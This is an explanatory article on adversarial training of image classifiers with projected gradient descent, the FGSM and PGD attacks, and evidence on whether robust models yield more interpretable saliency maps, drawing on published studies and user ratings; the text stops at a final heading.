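# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and the interpretability of the models it produces

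## What are saliency maps and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Before each training step, an algorithm slightly alters the training examples in whatever way most increases the model's error, and the model then has to learn the right answers for them. The method developed in image classification, where a change too small for a person to see can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT introduced its standard form in 2017.

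A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. Engineers use them to check, for example, whether a network that recognizes boats responds to the hull or to the water around it. The simplest kind displays the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. For an ordinary network, this map tends to look like noise with a faint trace of the object.

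Both techniques use the input gradient. An attack follows it to find the most harmful change to an image, and a saliency map displays it as an image. Training a network against such attacks could therefore also change its saliency maps. Researchers soon noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look less noisy and follow the outlines of objects, although the training does not require this.

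### The classifier, its loss and its input gradient

A classifier receives an image $x$ as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so $x$ has 3,072 entries. The network computes a score $z_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$. A loss function measures how bad the output is, usually as $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is near 0 when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

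Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, by small steps against the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, works equally well with the weights held fixed and the image as the variable. What comes out is the input gradient, a vector as long as the image itself. Saliency maps mostly use the gradient of one class score, $\nabla_x z_c$, and attacks mostly use the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$. For the loss above, the chain rule links them:

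$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c \left(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]\right)\nabla_x z_c$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score gradients of all classes, in which the correct class has a negative weight. Increasing the loss therefore means lowering the correct class's score and raising the scores of the competing classes.

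### From gradient to saliency map

The plain gradient map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which starts from a linear model. If the score is $w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight $w_i$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the entries of $\nabla_x z_c$. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these entries, kept the largest of the three color channels at each pixel, and drew the result. The computation needs one backward pass. They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and got a 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winning entry. That is respectable for a network trained without object positions, using only class labels, and it means that the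 gradient carries information about where the object is.

Gradient maps have two well-known defects. One is saturation, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with a function of a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, a common building block of modern networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so a gradient map would give no credit to the function's only input.

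Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, typically an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + a(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

$F$ is the output to be explained. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in $f$. In general, the attributions over all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black, however much the network depends on it.

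The other defect is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. Perhaps the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision, in which case the map is ugly and correct. Or perhaps the gradient at a single point is a poor measure of importance. They leaned towards the second, on the strength of a small experiment. They took an image and a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, moved in a straight line from the first to the second, and tracked the derivative at one pixel. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivative swung widely. If it fluctuates that much over an invisible distance, its value at any one point means little, and a local average should mean more. SmoothGrad computes that average from $n$ noisy copies of the image:

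$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x z_c(x + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye on 200 randomly chosen images. They also found that the maps get cleaner if the network is trained on noisy images, an early hint that the speckle depends on the trained network as much as on the method of drawing the map.

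Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces many small grids of activations, and each activation responds to some pattern at some position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid. It then adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is coarse and blurry but seldom speckled.

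A saliency map's appearance depends partly on how the software displays the gradients. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps them. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile. Showing absolute rather than signed values also changes the map, so two maps may look different only because of such settings.

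### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a model fail. Write the change as a vector $\delta$ and the changed image as $x + \delta$. "Slightly" needs a measure, and two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps one of these norms. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every value in the image at once by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is only 0.5, but it lets the attacker concentrate the entire change in a handful of pixels.

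In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes can do damage. Adding $\delta$ to the input of a linear model with weights $w$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. If every entry of $\delta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the matching weight, the contributions add up to $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are locally linear enough for the same thing to happen.

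The argument suggests an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, which computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and it raised the error to 99%. They were also the first to make training on adversarial examples fast. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds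 of noise. Random changes raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they cancel on average, and a network can withstand them while remaining vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change.

### Training on the worst case

Madry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust classifier should achieve:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

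The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change to a given image that produces the highest loss under the given weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss low on average. This single objective replaced a collection of attacks and defenses, but it left open how to solve the inner maximization, since the loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of $\delta$.

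They use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner part. The name is slightly misleading, because the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$, with every entry uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at $x + \delta_t$, keep only its signs, and move each entry of the perturbation by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
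3. Project the result back into the permitted set. For the ℓ∞ norm this means cutting off any entry that has gone beyond $\pm\varepsilon$. Implementations also keep the pixels themselves within their valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, $K$.
5. Update the weights with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_K, y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

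Steps 2 and 3 together make one formula, in which $\Pi$ stands for the projection:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ norm because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, the perturbation within a box that changes a linear function most is at a corner. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the attack normally divides the gradient by its length instead, and shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$.

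The random start lets the attack explore a different part of the box each time an image comes up in training, so Madry and colleagues saw no need for several starts per batch. They did use many starts to study the inner problem, and found that runs from 20 random points ended at different local peaks with almost the same loss. This suggests that if higher peaks exist, following gradients rarely finds them, which is why they hoped that a model that resists PGD would resist any attacker who relies on gradients. The pattern is empirical and has not been proved.

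Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, gives this as the reason the method is hard to scale up. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, still use the same loop nine years after the method was introduced, including the optional random start and the signed step.

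### An example with two pixels

A logistic classifier with two inputs, weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no bias is small enough to attack by hand. The image $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ has label +1 and margin $w^\top x = 0.5$. The margin is positive, so the model classifies the image correctly, with loss $\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) = 0.474$. The attack has a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.05. It starts at the image itself instead of at a random point to keep the numbers simple.

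The input gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of $w$, so its signs are $(-1, +1)$. The attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second:

| Attack step | Image | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.598 |

A third step would lead to (0.35, 0.65), which is outside the budget, so the projection would bring it back to (0.40, 0.60). That corner is the worst case. The margin there equals the clean margin minus $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 0.1 \times 3$. Because this reduction depends on the sum of the absolute weights, adversarial training favors sparse weights in linear models.

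With a learning rate of 1, ordinary training on the clean image would change the weights to (2.19, −0.81), while training on the perturbed image changes them to (2.18, −0.73). The first weight is nearly the same in both cases. The second, which had the wrong sign for this image, shrinks more in adversarial training because the attacker brightened its pixel. The margin against the worst perturbation would be 0.39 after the ordinary update and 0.43 after the adversarial one.

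With the same model's original weights, the gradient of the score is (2, −1) for every image, so SmoothGrad's averaging returns the same vector. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (1, −0.5), whose entries sum to the score of 0.5.

### Does the update point the right way?

Step 5 takes something for granted. The perturbation depends on the weights: change the weights, and the worst perturbation may change with them. Yet the update treats $\delta_K$ as a constant and differentiates only the loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from 1967, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$, where $S$ is a compact set and the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous. If a single $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

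$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

A tiny change in the weights either leaves the worst perturbation unchanged or moves it with no first-order effect on the loss. We can check this in the two-pixel model, where the worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)})$ and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Differentiating this loss gives the same update as plugging in the image (0.40, 0.60).

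Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, as do max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, so the loss is not continuously differentiable. PGD also finds local maxima, none of which is guaranteed to be the global maximum. Madry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They argued that training will practically never hit the kinks, which occupy a set of measure zero. They also argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update at least reduces the loss against that attack. They relied mainly on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise holds that the theorem does not strictly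 apply but the method works anyway, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) constructed a case in which the attacker solves the inner problem perfectly but the update still increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. This can happen when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, because a step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, and so raise the maximum.

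A two-pixel example shows how. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), the image is (0.15, 0) with label +1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and that inputs can be negative, as normalized pixels can. The attacker lowers the first pixel to 0.05, which gives a margin of 0.05. The second pixel has weight zero, so changing it doesn't affect the margin, and PGD leaves it at its random starting value, say +0.1. The update then moves the weights in the direction (0.05, 0.1), to $(1 + 0.05t,\ 0.1t)$ for some positive $t$. Because the second weight is now positive, the attacker's best choice for the second pixel is −0.1. The worst margin becomes $0.05 - 0.0075t$, so the model is less robust than before for every positive $t$.

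Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster in the early stages. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a common rescaling layer, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. A good direction at each step also doesn't guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated training as a game in which the classifier and attacker take turns choosing their best response to each other. They proved that even with a linear classifier this process can fail to converge, although the game has exactly one pure equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. The theory behind adversarial training is therefore weaker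 than the 2017 paper made it look, and confidence in the method has to come from its results.

### Why one step is too few, and why size matters

FGSM is PGD with a single step of full length, so training with it would take much less computation. But when Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, it classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly and 0.0% of PGD examples. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.3%, and it is suspicious for a network to do better under attack than without one. A one-step attack produces a narrow family of perturbations, computed using the correct label, and the network had learned to recognize that family. When the budget is small, the loss is close to linear across the whole box, and a single step lands near the worst point. With a larger budget, training can bend the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image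 leads somewhere harmless while high-loss points remain elsewhere in the box. PGD finds those points because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the robustness of FGSM training depends sharply on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, training at 2/255 gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. At 12/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00%, but accuracy on clean images was still 80.23%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. Adding a random start did not prevent it at that budget. One-step variants with stronger noise, or with a different norm for the step, kept a little over 30% accuracy under AutoAttack.

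Network size matters in adversarial training because a robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the data points, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. Madry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, doubling the size each time. The smallest could learn the digits from clean images, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide. Under PGD training, the narrow one reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under a 20-step attack, while the wide one reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The extra width therefore improved clean accuracy more than accuracy under attack.

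### Robust accuracy in 2017 and since

For MNIST, Madry and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, using 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under plain FGSM. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

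This network was small enough for Madry and colleagues to inspect its weights. The first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those three had a single nonzero weight. The layer had become a set of brightness thresholds, which remove small changes to dark pixels. They then tried building features like these into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled that network on every test image.

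CIFAR-10 was much harder. After adversarial training with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2/255, the wide network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same network had 95.2% and 3.5%. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory."

The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, is now 73.71% at the same budget, compared with 44.04% for the 2017 model. The score belongs to a very large network that trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A modified version of the network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench*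 (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry scores 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images, and that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with standard models of the same or the closest available architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Choosing an adversarially trained model for its cleaner gradients means accepting a loss of roughly that size.

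## Do people find the gradients of adversarially trained models easier to read?

The best-known pictures of readable gradients appeared in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, including Madry, 2018). The paper is mostly about the accuracy that networks lose when they become robust, and it presents the gradients near the end as an unexpected benefit. The team used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, with related classes merged into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. On each dataset, they trained a standard network and others to withstand PGD, then plotted the gradient of the loss for individual images.

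For the standard networks, the drawings look like static. For the adversarially trained ones, the large values lie along edges and other features that a person would notice in the photograph. This contrast comes from the gradients rather than the display settings, because Tsipras and colleagues processed the gradients very little. On the two photographic datasets, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to the range of pixel brightness, in the same way for every network. Rescaling hides how large each gradient is, so the drawings compare only patterns.

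The main figure shows a few chosen examples. An appendix adds ten randomly drawn images per dataset that show the same contrast between standard and adversarially trained models, so the choice of examples can't fully explain the difference. But Tsipras and colleagues judged the gradient images by eye, without a measurement or outside raters, and they called the experiments "only exploratory."

### Where the gradient leads

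Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on images with pixel values from 0 to 1 to see how following these gradients changes an image. Most of their budgets were far larger than those used in training, so that the attack could change the image visibly.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
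| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

When PGD attacks a standard network in this way, the result looks like the original image with noise on top, whereas the result for an adversarially trained network often looks like a member of another class. The limit on how much PGD could change the image was the same for every network, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. With adversarially trained networks, even the images on the straight line between the original and the attacked version look like plausible intermediate stages.

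The gradients of an adversarially trained network lead to images of other classes. This makes less likely the old suspicion that robust networks withstand attacks only because their gradients don't help the attacker, as happens after FGSM training with a large budget. The gradients also stayed meaningful surprisingly far beyond the changes the networks had learned to resist, even at an ℓ2 change of 40. Nobody could train a network to keep its answer under a change that large, because it can turn the picture into something else.

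### Making pictures with a classifier

If following the gradient adds features of a class to an image, a classifier can serve as an image generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with ResNet-50, a common image network, which they adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. To make a picture of class $y$, they fitted a normal distribution to the photographs of that class and drew a random starting image $x_0$ from it. Then they used PGD to lower the loss for $y$:

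$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

Apart from its starting point, this is an ordinary targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a label the attacker picks instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Santurkar and colleagues used 60 steps of length 1 and a budget of 40. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, that budget allows a typical pixel value to change by about a tenth of the brightness range. Their random samples show recognizable objects from many classes, although the classifier used to generate them labels only 45% of ImageNet images correctly.

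Santurkar and colleagues also scored the samples automatically. The Inception Score is high when a separate network classifies the generated images confidently and finds many different classes among them. On ImageNet, the samples scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN did much better on that measure, with 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly suggest that their samples, which are essentially adversarial examples, may have fooled the network that computes the Inception Score, since such examples often fool other networks too. That network's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for people's opinions of the images. On CIFAR-10, the samples scored worse than BigGAN even on the Inception Score, with 7.5 against 9.22.

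With small changes to the objective, the same classifier filled in missing patches, turned sketches into pictures and sharpened small photographs. In the sharpening test on restricted ImageNet, the enlarged images looked much crisper than those from bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging a picture. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the pixels match the true image, was only slightly better (21.53 compared with 21.30).

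A model's gradients can be readable even when the model doesn't reason as its users would like. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. With ℓ2 training, the gradient added or removed stripes. With ℓ∞ training, turning a zebra into a horse failed, apparently because the classifier had come to associate "horse" with blue sky. A person can easily read that result and see that the classifier learned the wrong thing.

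Other groups have since built on these properties. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021), Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues trained a generator to turn a robust network's internal activations back into images, and used it for style transfer and noise removal. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes using a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which forms an image out of noise in many small steps.

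### Rebuilding an image from its activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the layer just before the output. Its activations, written $R(x)$, are the network's representation of the image, and the class scores are a linear function of them. If that representation captures what a person sees, two images with nearly the same $R$ should look alike. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by taking a source image $x_1$ and an unrelated target image $x_2$, and changing the source until its representation matched the target's:

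$$\min_\delta\; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

The optimization could take up to 10,000 gradient steps, with practically no limit on the size of $\delta$. With a standard network, the result still looks almost exactly like the source, even though its representation is close to that of the target, a completely different picture. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembles the target in its main features, for many different sources. The method also worked for photographs from classes missing from the training data and for artificial patterns.

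Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment while forcing the result to stay near the source, to check whether the robust network also has a lookalike of the source with the target's representation, which the optimization had missed by taking a longer route. They could still match the target's representation closely in the standard network, but in the robust network they could not do so until the permitted distance was far larger than the training budget of 3. It seems that in a robust network, an image has to resemble the target to have the target's representation.

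In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues started from a photograph or from noise and changed the image to make a single entry of $R$ as large as possible. This mostly gave images without obvious meaning for standard networks, but recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs, for the robust network. In the robust network, the same entry gave the same feature from different starting points. The test photographs that activated an entry most strongly also contained the matching feature, which links the synthetic images to the network's behavior on real ones.

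Researchers could already get attractive pictures out of standard networks by adding constraints that favor natural-looking images, but a viewer then can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. Engstrom and colleagues got attractive pictures from a robust network without such constraints. That network was less accurate, classifying 57.90% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard one.

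### Asking people what they see

In all of this work, the researchers judged their own pictures. "Easier to read" can mean at least three things: a saliency map looks tidy, people say that they understand or trust it, or people can use it to predict what the model will do. A map that meets one of these standards may not meet the others. For example, a program that traced the outlines in every photograph would produce tidy maps that viewers might well trust, but the maps would contain no information about any model.

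In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used almost the same reconstruction procedure as Engstrom and colleagues, and asked people to identify the results. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at some layer, started from white noise, and adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. The network gives the metamer and the original the same label. Participants saw an image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

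Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision networks in two experiments with 22 and 21 participants. People recognized metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance for metamers from the last layers. Many of these last-layer images look like noise. The participants' mistakes showed no reliable pattern, so the images didn't consistently suggest another object either.

They then tested whether changes intended to make networks more robust would also make the metamers easier to recognize. Some changes to training or architecture did, but in every model people still found late-layer metamers much harder to recognize than natural images. Some of the changes that improved recognition did not improve robustness, so the two are not simply the same property. These results are a reason for caution about optimistic interpretations of the reconstructions by Engstrom and colleagues.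 An expert can see how a picture in a figure resembles the target printed beside it, even when a stranger would find the picture hard to name.

Feather and colleagues also found that if people could recognize a model's metamers, other models usually could too. They concluded that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks don't, in addition to those its task requires it to ignore.

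An earlier, smaller study asked people about adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared a standard network, a network trained on the output probabilities of an earlier one, and a network trained with a penalty on large input gradients. They altered images of digits until each network mistook them for a chosen wrong digit. They used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time on MNIST, and applied FGSM repeatedly on photographs of house numbers. Eleven participants each saw 30 of the altered images without the original labels and entered the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely give, or none if no digit seemed plausible.

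On MNIST, participants' first choice was the wrong digit in 16.4% of cases for the gradient-penalized network and 2.0% for the standard one. The gap was smaller on house numbers, at 46.3% against 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted how often a mistake was "reasonable," meaning that a participant found the wrong digit plausible or could see no digit at all. This definition is generous because it includes attacks that ruin the image. The rates were 41.8% against 26.0% on MNIST and 81.5% against 63.3% on house numbers, but with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, the differences are suggestive at best. In their comments, though, several participants called the gradient-penalized network's examples convincing, and most saw little difference between those of the other two networks.

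This test did not include any adversarially trained networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained some for other experiments and thought the gradients of those networks were only slightly more interpretable than those of standard networks. But they trained with single-step FGSM on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so their impression is weak evidence about PGD training. They noted that a larger study should include adversarial training.

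### Ratings of saliency maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw plain gradient maps for ten images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, and ten from CIFAR-10. For each image, they saw one map from each of three networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a filter that smooths its internal activations. The 60 maps appeared in random order, and the students didn't know which network had produced which map.

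The students rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statements that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and that they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and picked the one that was easiest to understand. The last two columns below give the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, which Bhusal and colleagues report separately from the user study.

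| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Preferred | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, which is more than the typical spread among individual ratings. This is good evidence that people with some training in the field prefer these maps, but it is less clear that they like them. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so on average the students went from disagreeing that the map was sufficient to being neutral. Smoothing added another third of a point for sufficiency and almost nothing for trust.

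The preference shares need some care because two of the three options were adversarially trained and probably drew choices from each other. Together, those two received 85% of the choices. Bhusal and colleagues also report p-values as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, which a paired comparison of 65 people can't produce. The tests must have wrongly treated ratings by the same student as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This hardly matters for the large difference between standard and adversarially trained networks, but it matters more for the trust gain of 0.06 from smoothing.

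The students' comments suggest that they were rating how well each map matched the photograph. They called the standard network's maps "too noisy" and those of the adversarially trained network "sharper but incomplete," with parts of the object's structure missing. They typically praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better. A participant can make these judgments without knowing anything about the network, and the outline-tracing program would do very well by this standard.

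Students trusted the classifications of the adversarially trained networks more, even though these networks were wrong about twice as often as the standard ones on ordinary images. The students weren't told the error rates. But a good explanation should help people decide when to rely on a model, so that they trust it more on images it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The study reports only averages over all images, so it can't show whether the maps did this.

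Both datasets also consist of tiny images, and Bhusal and colleagues used an ℓ∞ training budget of 0.1 for both, about three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The ratings may not carry over to large photographs or to training with a smaller budget.

### Do the maps match where experts look?

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, compared saliency maps with eye movements instead of asking people for their opinions. They used photographs of 200 kinds of birds, for which other researchers had recorded where experts looked while identifying the bird. For each photograph, they measured the overlap between the pixels with the highest saliency and those that drew the most attention from the experts. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%.

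| Training strength $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% overlap, ordinary ℓ2 version | 33.42 | 32.92 | 33.52 | 34.22 | 31.83 |
| Top 10% overlap, ordinary ℓ2 version | 41.81 | 41.11 | 40.89 | 42.05 | 39.84 |
| Top 5% overlap, weighted by gaze | 33.42 | 35.07 | 38.74 | 42.63 | 50.62 |

Ordinary adversarial training made almost no difference to the overlap, which was slightly lower at the highest perturbation strength $\varepsilon$ than without adversarial training. The overlap rose only when Gong and colleagues used the experts' gaze in training to penalize gradients in parts of the image that the experts ignored, and accuracy then fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. Gong and colleagues appear to compute each perturbation in a single gradient step, so full PGD training might give a different result.

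The flat numbers are consistent with the ratings in the user study. Without gaze-weighted training, the saliency maps tend to cover the whole bird, while experts concentrate on a distinctive part such as the head, so a clean map can be easy to read and still score poorly. Gong and colleagues conclude that on complex images networks rely on different features from those experts use, and that these features may also be useful. If so, an accurate map should sometimes differ from where experts look, and training that forces the two to match changes the model as well as its map.

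### Can people predict the model better?

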